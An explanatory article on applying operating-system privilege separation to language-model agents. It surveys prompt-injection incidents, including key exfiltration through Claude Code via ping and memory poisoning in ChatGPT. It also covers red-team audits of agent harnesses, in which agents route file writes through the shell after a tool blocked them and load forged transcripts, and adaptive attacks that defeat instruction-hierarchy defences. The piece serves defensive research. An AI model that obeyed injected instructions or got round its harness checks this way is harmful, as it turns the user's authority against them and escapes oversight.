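# Operating system privilege separation applied to systems of language models

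## Privilege rings, reference monitors and how a language-model agent works

Privilege separation divides a computer system into parts with different amounts of authority, so that a faulty or hostile program in one part cannot use the authority of another. Operating systems have relied on it since the 1960s. The most powerful part, the kernel, controls memory, files and devices, and other programs can use them only through the kernel. Since 2023, researchers have tried to build the same separation into agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished.

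A language-model agent that reads an email may obey an instruction in it, even if a stranger wrote it, and then act with its user's authority. A computer that runs a stranger's program faces much the same danger, and operating system designers developed defences against it fifty years ago. Whether those defences work for language models depends on which properties of the original machines they relied on.

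### Rings and gates

Privilege rings come from Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT built with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Laboratories. Many people used one Multics machine at once. They had different goals and answered to different authorities, yet they wanted to share programs and data. Schroeder and Saltzer (1972), in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, described the processor hardware that would let them do so safely. Each process (the running computation of one logged-in user) has a fixed number of rings, numbered from 0 upward; Multics settled on eight. If A(n) stands for everything the process may read, write or execute while it is in ring n, the defining rule is

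A(m) ⊆ A(n) whenever m > n.

Ring 0 can therefore do whatever any other ring can do, and ring 7 has the least authority.

Multics divides memory into segments, each holding, for example, a program or a body of data. Every segment has a descriptor with three flags (read, write, execute) and three ring numbers, R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3. If the flags allow it, code running in rings 0 to R1 may write the segment, code in rings 0 to R2 may read it, and code in rings R1 to R2 may execute it. A processor register holds the current ring, and the processor compares it with the descriptor's ring numbers on every memory reference. This comparison adds almost no overhead, because the processor has to fetch the descriptor anyway to locate the segment.

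The third number, R3, controls inward calls. A user's program in ring 4 often needs something that only ring 0 can do, such as starting a disk transfer. Code in rings R2 + 1 to R3 may enter the segment only at a gate, one of a short list of entry points, and the processor then switches the current ring down to R2. If a supervisor segment has R1 = R2 = 0 and R3 = 5, a program in ring 4 can call one of its gates, and the supervisor's code then runs in ring 0. A call from ring 4 to any other address in the segment fails, and a program in ring 6 cannot enter at all.

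Gates alone leave a hole. Callers pass arguments, often in the form of addresses ("put the result here"), and a ring 0 procedure can write to places that its ring 4 caller cannot. A caller could hand over the address of a protected table and have the supervisor overwrite it. Multics closes the hole by computing an effective ring for each address, which is the highest number among these: the current ring, the ring number in the pointer, and, for every intermediate word that the processor consults on the way to the final address, the ring number in that word and the R1 of the segment that holds it. R1 belongs in the list because it is the outermost ring that could have written the word. The processor then checks the access as though the code were running in the effective ring. An address that ring 4 could have influenced gets only ring 4's rights, even when the supervisor uses it. (Schemes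 that label the data in a model's input follow the same logic and let the least trusted influence decide.)

A few instructions could undo all of this protection, including the one that sets the address of the descriptors, so the processor executes them only in ring 0.

The core of the Multics supervisor ran in ring 0, the rest of it in ring 1, and ordinary user programs in ring 4. A user who borrowed a program from a stranger could run it in ring 5, where it could touch only what the user chose to expose. This protection works in only one direction, so a program in ring 4 is safe from one in ring 5 but has no defence against one in ring 1. Schroeder and Saltzer concede that nested rings make no provision for "mutually suspicious programs" inside one process. They accepted this limit because the strict ordering made the hardware cheap and the design easy to understand.

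Outward calls also fitted the ring design badly. When a ring 1 procedure calls one in ring 4, the ring 4 procedure may be unable to read its arguments, and its return is an inward move that needs a temporary gate. The Multics hardware left this case to software. That is awkward for agent designs that hand untrusted text to a less privileged model, because they make the same kind of call.

### One system call on an x86 processor

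The x86 processors in most personal computers and servers have four rings, but mainstream operating systems use only two: ring 0 for the kernel and ring 3 for everything else. Two bits of a register named CS hold the current ring. *CPU Rings, Privilege, and Protection*, a blog post, explains that the processor maintains those bits itself. A program cannot load a value of its choice into them, and only instructions that transfer control can change the register.

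Say a text editor in ring 3 wants the contents of a file.

1. The editor puts the number of the service it wants, here "read", in one register and its arguments in others. The newsletter article *dissecting the syscall instruction* lists six fixed registers for arguments. A read uses three of them, for the file's number, the address where the data should go and the count of bytes.
2. The editor executes the instruction SYSCALL. According to the instruction's reference page, *SYSCALL*, the processor saves the address of the editor's next instruction and the status flags, then clears whichever flags the kernel has selected in advance.
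3. The processor takes the address of the kernel's entry point from a special register and sets the privilege level to 0. The kernel filled that register at start-up, and ring 3 code cannot alter it. The editor decides when to enter the kernel and has no say in where.
4. The kernel switches to its own working memory, looks up the service number and checks the arguments. Does this file number belong to a file that the editor has open for reading? Does the destination lie in the editor's own memory?
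5. The kernel copies the bytes and executes a return instruction, which restores the saved address and flags and sets the level back to 3.

Multics had many gates and checked argument addresses in hardware, whereas this x86 mechanism has a single entry point and leaves the checking to kernel software. In both, an untrusted program can request anything, but only through a designated entry point and in a predefined format. The decision does not depend on why the editor requested the file.

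### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, set out what rings or any similar mechanism must achieve. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and its panel assumed that one of them was malicious and could run any program he wrote. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, a device or another program against a list of permitted kinds of access.

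He set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can switch it off. It must run on every access, and any programs that bypass it become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works in all cases.

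Anderson tested a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. However, programs called the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement suspended, so the check did not cover every access. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would have made the monitor 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to analyse. The system was not tamper-proof either, since several penetration exercises had already succeeded.

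The trusted computing base is the set of parts of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The reference monitor belongs to that base, and the third requirement is that it be small enough to analyse. A language model has billions of parameters, and no one can analyse its behaviour on every input, so a design that puts the model inside the trusted computing base fails that requirement.

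### Whose authority a program uses

The rules that a reference monitor enforces can be discretionary or mandatory. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else may use it. *Discretionary access control (DAC)*, a definition from the US standards institute NIST, adds that a subject with access may also be free to pass the information, or its own privileges, to others. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules, and neither users nor their programs can loosen them. In the military example in NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)*, the owner of a top-secret document cannot reclassify it as secret. The difference matters when a program is hostile. A program normally acts with the discretion of the person who runs it, so if the user may share a file with the world, a Trojan horse on the user's machine may do so too under discretionary rules.

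The principle of least privilege is that designers should give every program and user only the authority the job requires. A program can still go wrong, but it does less damage.

Neither privilege rings nor reference monitors deal with a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a commercial time-sharing company. Staff had given the compiler a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

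Every check had worked, and Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but users had good reason to want that. It could refuse to write into its own directory, but the directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have a right to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its licence, and no way to indicate which one applied to a given write. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

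His preferred remedy is the capability. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user without rights to the billing file has no ticket to give. The effective ring in Multics provides similar protection for memory addresses, because the supervisor uses the caller's rights when it accesses memory on the caller's behalf. The compiler went wrong because it received a file name, a string of characters with no rights attached and no record of who had supplied it, and language models receive nearly all their input in that form.

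### The agent loop and prompt injection

In an agent, an ordinary program called the harness runs the model. The harness first joins the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text. This text is the context, the model's entire input for one response. If the model's response contains a tool call, a structured request for an outside action, the harness carries out the action, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. Only the harness has direct access to files or bank accounts, so it can also refuse a tool call. So far, the model is much like a process that makes system calls to a kernel.

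The analogy with an operating system breaks down inside the model's context, where the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all sit in a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The harness can put markers around the web page, but the markers are also tokens, and only the model's training makes it treat the marked text differently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google and six other institutions, contrasts this with older systems, which have protections that a language model's input lacks. Processors can mark a region of memory as non-executable, and databases accept prepared statements, which fix the command before any user data arrives.

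In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in data that a model will read, and the model obeys the text as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the model or the machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes eleven real attacks, one of which targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a configuration file and then run `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds. The address lookup for `ping` carried the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but `ping` had been left out by mistake. Even a perfect reference monitor would have allowed the attack, because it enforces the rules it is given, and the error was in the rules.

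In another of the attacks, the attacker used a document or website to plant instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker in the web addresses of invisible images. The injected text had moved from an untrusted source into a store that the app treated as the user's own preferences.

The position paper reports that persistent attackers have got past both explicit delimiters and detectors that search data for hidden instructions. It conjectures that they will always get past defences that rely on the model alone. The conjecture is unproven, but the evidence so far supports it. The paper's advice, which does not depend on the conjecture being true, is to treat the model as an operating system treats a process, as something that may turn hostile, and to enforce the rules from outside the model.

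### The supplier's invoice

An assistant in a company's accounts department might have the tools `read_inbox`, `read_file`, `pay(account, amount)` and `send_email(to, body)`. Its user asks it to pay the invoice in the supplier's latest email if it matches the purchase order. When nothing goes wrong, the assistant reads the inbox and finds an invoice for 4,200 euros, payable to account 1180. It opens the purchase order, finds the same goods and the same total, and calls `pay(1180, 4200)`.

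Now an outsider has added a line to the email, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed to account 7702 and asking the reader to send a copy of the purchase order to an unfamiliar address.

The second request needs `send_email`, but the user's task does not. Least privilege would block the request by withholding that tool, provided someone can work out from one English sentence which tools the task requires. This is harder than setting permissions for a phone app, whose developer can list them in advance because the app does a fixed set of jobs, while an agent gets a new job with every request.

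The change of account is a worse problem, because the task needs `pay` and the assistant can't ignore the email that contains the invoice. The call `pay(7702, 4200)` has the right form, comes from the right agent and matches the amount on the purchase order. A check on whether this assistant may pay invoices would pass. The assistant has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, because it uses the user's authority to send money to an account that a stranger chose.

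Most published tests of defences against such attacks use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools for settings such as office work and banking, sets it a legitimate task, and plants text with an attacker's goal in some of the tool results. Ordinary code then checks the outcome. The benchmark measures utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. It also measures how often the attacker's goal is achieved. Both measures are needed because an agent that never calls a tool would be safe but useless. A success rate of zero for the attacker shows only that the attacks in the test failed. Anderson had the same complaint about the "tiger teams" that broke into computers for the military in his day. No team had yet failed, but he wrote that if one did, the only conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown.

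### Five assumptions behind rings

Privilege rings work because processors and the programs that run on them have certain properties. If a language model replaces the program or the kernel, it is an open question whether each of the following properties still holds.

1. Levels are ordered. For any two rings, one has all the rights of the other and possibly more. The parties to the invoice do not line up so neatly. The supplier may properly say which account to pay and has no business asking for files, while the user who can order the payment does not know the account number.

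2. A program cannot change its own level. The processor keeps the current ring where ring 3 code cannot write it. In a context, a sentence claiming to come from the administrator consists of the same tokens whoever wrote it. Unless the harness keeps a record of authority somewhere else, the claim and the fact look alike.

3. Every crossing passes a gate with fixed arguments. A system call carries a service number and a few values of known size. `pay(account, amount)` comes close to this. The body of `send_email` does not, and what `read_inbox` returns is free text of any length from anyone who knows the address.

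4. The machine can tell code from data. Multics had an execute flag on every segment. Real systems bend this rule, since a shell script is data to the processor and a program to the shell, but some program still has to decide to run the script. Agents often have to pick up new instructions as they work, from manuals or tool descriptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with a browser that loads scripts while a page is open. The browser usually has an explicit web address for each script and can confine what it loads. For an agent the source of an instruction is hard to establish, and confinement is missing or works only some of the time.

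5. The gatekeeper behaves the same on every run. A ring check compares small integers, so equal inputs always give equal answers and an attack that fails today will fail tomorrow. A language model usually samples its output at random from a range of likely continuations, and a change of wording can shift that range. If a model guards the gate, an attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase and try again.

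## Which part of an agent plays the kernel, and what audits of deployed agents found

A kernel decides which requests go through, so whoever controls the kernel controls the machine. Anyone applying operating system security to an agent must first decide which part of the agent acts as the kernel. Researchers have given three answers since 2023, treating the language model as the kernel, an untrusted user or the processor.

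### The model as kernel

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described language models as "the kernel process of a new Operating System", a remark quoted in Lin, Pao and colleagues' survey of such comparisons, *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023) developed this comparison. In its account, a language model takes a request, splits it into sub-tasks, picks tools and combines the results, much as a kernel carries out the system calls behind a user's command. Agents are the applications that run on top of the model.

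This is a fair description of which part does the planning, but a poor security design. The paper lists enforcing security measures among a kernel's duties, so a model that takes over the kernel's role must enforce them too. Any email the model reads then goes straight into the kernel, as if Multics had loaded a stranger's program into ring 0.

Nobody can verify a model in the way Anderson required of a reference monitor. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons why a model is a bad foundation for security. If a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. And because it computes with continuous quantities instead of a fixed set of instructions, attackers can use optimisation methods to find harmless-looking inputs that make it break the rules. Christodorescu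 and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

*AIOS* (2024), a system from an overlapping group of researchers, uses ordinary software as its kernel: a scheduler, managers for context, memory and storage, and an access manager that checks permissions and can involve the user. Agents send system calls to these modules, which use the host operating system to reach the hardware. The context manager can save the state of a model's unfinished response and restore it later, much as a conventional kernel does when it switches a processor between programs. Lin and colleagues list *AIOS* among the systems that treat the model as the kernel, but that label fits the 2023 vision better. The difference matters for security because the wording of an email cannot change the result of an access check written in ordinary code.

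### The model as untrusted user

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the context to memory, and files to disk storage. An operating system has to stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing email and runs malicious software. By the same reasoning, the harness has to enforce its rules even when an attacker fully controls what the model writes.

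*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a separate layer for this job, between the agents and the conventional kernel. The conventional kernel would still manage memory and devices, while the new layer would determine who may speak for whom, what may enter a model's context, how much to trust each stored memory, and what a tool may do on the machine.

Treating the model as a user determines where the checks go, but not what they should allow. A kernel lets users do anything their rights permit, and an agent normally has the rights of the person it serves. A harness that treats every request from the model as untrusted could therefore still approve the fraudulent payment in the invoice example.

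### The model as processor

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat the model and its context as the processor and the software around them as the operating system. They count an agent as an operating system if it shares the host's resources among several activities, makes programs go through a fixed interface to reach those resources, and keeps state that shapes later sessions. Unlike a plain chatbot, which does none of these things, five widely used agents do all three: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT.

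The title means that any action the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether the model is following the user, a web page or a downloaded file. "Ring 0" is a figure of speech here, since the agent still runs in ring 3 of the physical processor and cannot exceed its user's rights. The complaint is that the agent has only one level of authority inside it.

The comparison between a language model and a processor is weak on the point that matters most for privilege separation. Multics depended on its processor to hold the current ring and check it on every memory reference. A language model does neither, so in an agent the operating system would have to protect itself from its own processor. Li and colleagues do not study the model's failings and use them only to explain why the harness cannot rely on the model's output.

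In practice, this leads to the same rule as the untrusted-user mapping, which is that the harness has to do the enforcing. Lin and colleagues draw a similar division in general terms, putting the model on a "probabilistic execution plane" and scheduling and permissions on a "deterministic control plane", though their paper is conceptual and has no experiments. The choice between the last two mappings mainly affects what researchers look for. Pirch and colleagues attacked several agents to see whether the harness could contain a hostile user, while Li and colleagues went through operating system textbooks and asked which of the mechanisms described there an agent has.

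### Four personal assistants under attack

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant, released in November 2025, that runs on its user's own machine and can reach files, email, calendars and online accounts. It gains new abilities from skills, which anyone can publish and which consist of written instructions, sometimes bundled with programs. Pirch and colleagues compared OpenClaw with three related systems. IronClaw reimplements it with security as a main goal. Nanobot has a deliberately small core, with a main loop of fewer than 6,000 lines. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

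They looked for nine protections that operating systems have:

- a fixed interface to files and devices
- process isolation
- sandboxing
- separate privileges for each application
- network filtering
- programming languages that rule out common memory errors
- a small trusted computing base
- logs that programs cannot tamper with
- data execution prevention, which stops the processor from running data as code

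All four agents lacked process isolation. An operating system gives each process its own memory, and programs that work in sequence exchange only what they explicitly pass on. These agents put the output of every tool into one shared context, where text from one tool can influence the next call. The researchers suggest giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs, but found no agent that tried this.

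The other protections were mostly partial. IronClaw sandboxes the tools it calls directly, but not those it calls through a separate tool server. It has four broad permissions, where a phone would have many narrow ones. NemoClaw confines the whole agent and was the only one to filter network traffic comprehensively, but a skill could replace a trusted tool with another program. Most of the agents kept simple log files that a malicious skill could overwrite.

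The researchers then tried 16 attacks on each agent. Some came from a malicious skill and others from a "peer", a person allowed to message the agent. Before each test they restored the virtual machine to a clean state, and they monitored the agent's actions from the host's kernel instead of relying on its replies. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded.

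| Protection under test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Process isolation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logging | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

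Sandboxing made the clearest difference. Nanobot resisted all five attacks in the sandboxing group, but its sandbox is off by default, and the researchers had turned it on as the documentation recommends. IronClaw did no better than Nanobot overall, and four of the attacks failed against it only because they did not apply to it.

Two attacks worked on every agent. One extracted another user's data, and the other made the agent send a message to someone outside the conversation. NemoClaw's network filter blocked visits to arbitrary web addresses but did not stop the unwanted message. An agent that works through a messaging service must be able to reach that service, so a list of permitted web addresses cannot restrict whom it messages.

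These results come from one open-weight model, Qwen3.5. When the researchers repeated the attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, while IronClaw's results changed in a single case. They conclude that the choice of model hardly affects a substantial part of the attacks. That is true of IronClaw, but the OpenClaw totals clearly depend on the model as well as the harness. The researchers did not adapt their prompts to get past GPT-5.5's refusals on OpenClaw, so a determined attacker may succeed more often. In the one IronClaw case that changed, the harness still let GPT-5.5 read the other user's secret, and the model only redacted it in the reply.

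### A checklist of 116 mechanisms

Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out because they considered their tools and privileges more tightly controlled. Li and colleagues studied those agents in detail. They took their checklist from standard operating system textbooks, not from papers about agents, so that it would include mechanisms agents lack altogether. It has 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, such as files, scheduling and identity. For each one they looked for a counterpart in product documentation, source code and research papers, and gave it a verdict:

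- Isomorphic (11 mechanisms): the agent has it with essentially the same meaning, so existing defences carry over. Reading a file is an example.
- Degraded (26): the function exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route avoids.
- Missing (65): they found no counterpart.
- Mutated (14): a counterpart exists but works differently enough that the usual reasoning fails. Resuming a session, for example, restores its text but not the running programs.

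The distinction between isomorphic and degraded follows Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. A rule that exists only in the prompt cannot meet these requirements.

These four numbers already add up to 116, but the paper also marks nine mechanisms as "novel", meaning problems specific to agents. All nine already have another verdict: six are missing, including the privilege ring, two are mutated and one is degraded. The paper is therefore slightly wrong to say that each mechanism gets one of five verdicts. "Novel" is also an odd label for items on a list drawn entirely from operating system textbooks.

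Seven of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms are ordinary functions. The other four are protections at the boundary between the agent and its host: virtual machines, sandboxes, separate memory for each process, and hooks that let code inspect a tool call before it runs. A sandbox can limit the damage an agent does to the rest of the machine, but it does not separate a stranger's email from the user's request inside the agent.

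The count of 65 missing mechanisms is a rough measure of how much is absent. Five of the entries only refer to another entry; resource limits, for example, appear under both isolation and accounting. Removing those five lowers the share of missing mechanisms only from 56% to 54%. The bigger problem is that the count weights a crash report the same as a privilege ring, even though a better crash report would stop few attackers.

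### Thirteen experiments on coding agents

It is often unclear from the documentation whether code enforces a rule or the model is only instructed to follow it. Li and colleagues therefore ran thirteen experiments, covering 25 of the mechanisms, on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run used a fresh container with no route to the internet.

In scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model. These runs show whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose. In real-model runs, all three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and the researchers ran each test five times. Five identical results are weak evidence of a general rule, because the 95% confidence interval for five successes out of five extends down to a true rate of 57%. The researchers therefore report only that they saw no exception in five runs.

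They tested several permission modes, including "bypass", in which the agent acts without the usual approvals. In that mode, only Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked writes outside the project folder, but a shell command could write to the same place in all three products. With no attacker involved, the real model driving Gemini CLI wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

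The paper's summary is that access checks are in individual tools rather than in the process. However, its evidence for the shell comes from bypass mode. In the stricter modes, Codex CLI relies on a sandbox enforced by the host's kernel, and Claude Code asks the user for approval. Both protections held, according to the results table.

Network checks had the same weakness. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the destination, but a scripted shell command reached an internal server under all three products. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the server in five runs out of five and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, although the scripted command had shown that the route was open. The model was the same each time, so the difference probably comes from the products' instructions and tools.

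Resumed sessions failed in a different way. The products save each session as a transcript and reload it when the user returns. The researchers added a forged record to the saved file, and in all 24 runs the harness loaded it as a message from the user. The harness ignored records in the wrong format. The researchers' first forgery was malformed, so every product passed the test, which nearly misled them. An attacker would need write access to the user's files, so the researchers do not call this an exploit. But Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode, so an agent under an attacker's influence might already have that access.

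When the Multics processor followed an address stored in memory, it took account of the outermost ring that could have written that address. The coding agents keep no such history for their transcripts, so a record labeled as the user's gets the user's authority, whoever wrote it. Resuming a session did not restore its permission mode. Claude Code did restore a scheduled task, but the task failed to run during the test.

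In several other experiments, the researchers found the same reliance on files that the agent can change. In all three products, notes written in one session came back as instructions in the next. In bypass mode, all three agents could also edit their own settings files, though the researchers did not check whether the new settings took effect.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can have a second model approve or reject actions. When the researchers made this monitor fail, with either a malformed reply or no reply, the harness blocked the action every time. The monitor still reads text written by the agent, including the action it has to judge, and nobody tested whether it could be manipulated into approving something harmful.

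The experiments confirmed the verdict from the documentation for 16 of the 25 mechanisms. Another 7 needed a more precise description, and the verdict on the other 2 changed from missing to degraded. Those 2 were the identifiers for running tasks and the labels identifying which agent sent a message. Claude Code does have a command to stop a task by its identifier, but the command reported success while the process kept running.

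Another 7 verdicts rest on published measurements, attacks or documentation, and the other 84 rest on the researchers' analysis alone. They estimate that at least half of the checklist would still count as missing if experiments overturned those verdicts as often as they overturned the tested ones. But they chose the 25 verdicts they tested partly because documentation could not settle them, so the error rate among the rest could be higher or lower. The tests also used one model and ran unattended, and their results apply to particular versions of products that change often. The experiments measured whether a boundary held, not how often a real attack would succeed.

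### Five problems without a ready-made defence

Li and colleagues identify five problems where they say no operating system defence carries over to agents, because each defence relies on a property that agents lack.

1. The agent writes its own audit log. An operating system's kernel keeps records that the program under scrutiny cannot alter, whereas an agent's transcript is a file within its reach.
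2. Resuming a session loads whatever the saved file contains, so a forged record can introduce instructions without any prompt injection.
3. The agent has no trusted clock. A false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs, because the model checked the system's date for itself. But when a tool returned a false time, the agent accepted it in all 15 runs.
4. Errors arrive as text. An operating system reports a failure as a numeric code, while a failed tool call returns a message that the model has to interpret. Whoever controls the message can influence what the agent does next.
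5. Tokens are both computing power and money. An attacker who makes an agent waste them runs up a bill, which a conventional limit on memory or processor time does not cap.

Operating system defences could work for most of this list, so "No defence transfers" is too strong. A harness could store the log where the agent cannot write, verify a saved session before loading it, read the time from the host and stop a task when it reaches a spending limit. The paper recommends all four measures, and none requires a model to interpret anything.

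Error messages are harder to fix. The researchers propose that the harness turn errors into codes and handle them before the model sees them, which would work for a timeout or a missing file. But a coding agent often needs the full text of a compiler error to repair the program, and that text can quote a file that an attacker wrote.

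## Privilege levels taught to a single model

Agents lack internal levels of authority, and model developers have tried to add them through training. They rank the sources of text and train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. This technique comes closer than any other to putting privilege rings inside one model.

### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) compares the models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode. It proposes ranking messages by source, with the developer's system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool results.

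The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should answer in Spanish if a customer asks it to. When an instruction contradicts the higher-ranked ones or has nothing to do with them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. To simplify, they treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as conflicting.

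After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better than a version trained without the hierarchy, by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Explaining the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training. The trained model rejected more harmless requests on two tests designed to provoke that mistake. Wallace and colleagues also expected powerful attacks to keep working.

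OpenAI later added a developer rank between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th rank accepts, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Instructions at each privilege level can narrow the set of responses that higher levels allow. The model ignores an instruction that would leave no acceptable response.

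Even a model that followed this rule perfectly could pay the fraudulent invoice. The user asked the assistant to pay the invoice in the supplier's email but did not name an account, so paying account 7702, which the email names, is consistent with the instructions at every rank. The stricter training of 2024, which taught the model to ignore all instructions in tool results, would help only if the model treated the new account number as an instruction. It could just as well treat the number as one of the facts it was sent to look up.

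Adding more privilege levels does not guarantee that a model will obey them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its five-level hierarchy to a "no write up" rule, under which a low-ranking source cannot alter anything above it. An operating system enforces such a rule by refusing the write, whereas training can only penalise violations, which this method does according to their severity.

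### How the methods mark text

The model can apply a ranking only if it can tell the rank of each piece of text. Chat models receive special tokens that show where each message begins and who supplied it, and the instruction hierarchy relies on these role markers.

Spotlighting needs no training because it relies on delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and on prompt instructions to treat the two differently. StruQ (structured queries) puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to ignore any instruction in the data part. That suits a task like summarising a document, but it gives only two privilege levels, and text at the lower level can never contain a legitimate request. SecAlign teaches the same separation through preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses to the same input.

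Researchers are still looking for better ways to produce such pairs. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) runs a short program for each of two conflicting text-processing instructions, which produces both responses without using a model to write them.

### Why a trained rank is not a ring

Suppose the supplier's email contains a passage that claims to come from the system administrator.

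1. The harness marks the email as a tool result and adds it to the context.
2. The model learns the email's rank only from that marker, which sits beside the forged claim in the context and not in a protected register. A careful harness can remove special tokens from the email, but it cannot remove every sentence that sounds like an administrator.
3. The model uses the whole sequence to compute how likely each possible next token is. Training makes it likely that the marker will outweigh the claim, but the attacker's words enter the same calculation and can shift the odds.
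4. Because the output is a random draw from those odds, a failed attack may work on another try. If each attempt works with probability p, then at least one of n independent attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. For an access that a ring check refuses, p is zero.

Training also makes the markers more valuable to an attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged markers gives more influence to whatever text carries them, so the harness has to label text correctly. The coding agents that loaded a forged transcript record as a user message got this labeling wrong, and even a model that obeyed the hierarchy perfectly would have given the forgery the user's rank.

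Li and colleagues checked these defences against Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor.

| Defence | Cannot be bypassed | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Spotlighting | No | No | No |
| Instruction hierarchy | Partly | No | No |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Partly | No | No |

The audit's text is harsher than its table, since it lists the instruction hierarchy among the defences that fail all three requirements. The table's "partly" seems fairer, because training influences every response, even though the model may still violate the hierarchy. The verdict on tampering also needs qualifying, because an email cannot change the ranking that training stored in the model's weights. It can still change how the model applies that ranking to one response, which is all an attacker needs. The failure on verifiability is the clearest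 of the three. Checks outside the model did better in the same audit.

### What determined attackers achieved

Developers often test a defence by replaying a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. In one method, a language model proposed variations on an attack and a search program kept the most promising. In another, they trained the attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks.

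On the AgentDojo benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as rarely as 1% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time, and people in a red-teaming contest found 265 successful attacks. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of SecAlign for agents, from 2% to 96%. The StruQ test set an easier goal, making the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task, and the trained attacker succeeded in every case. Against the trained defences, it mostly succeeded by imitating system-level messages.

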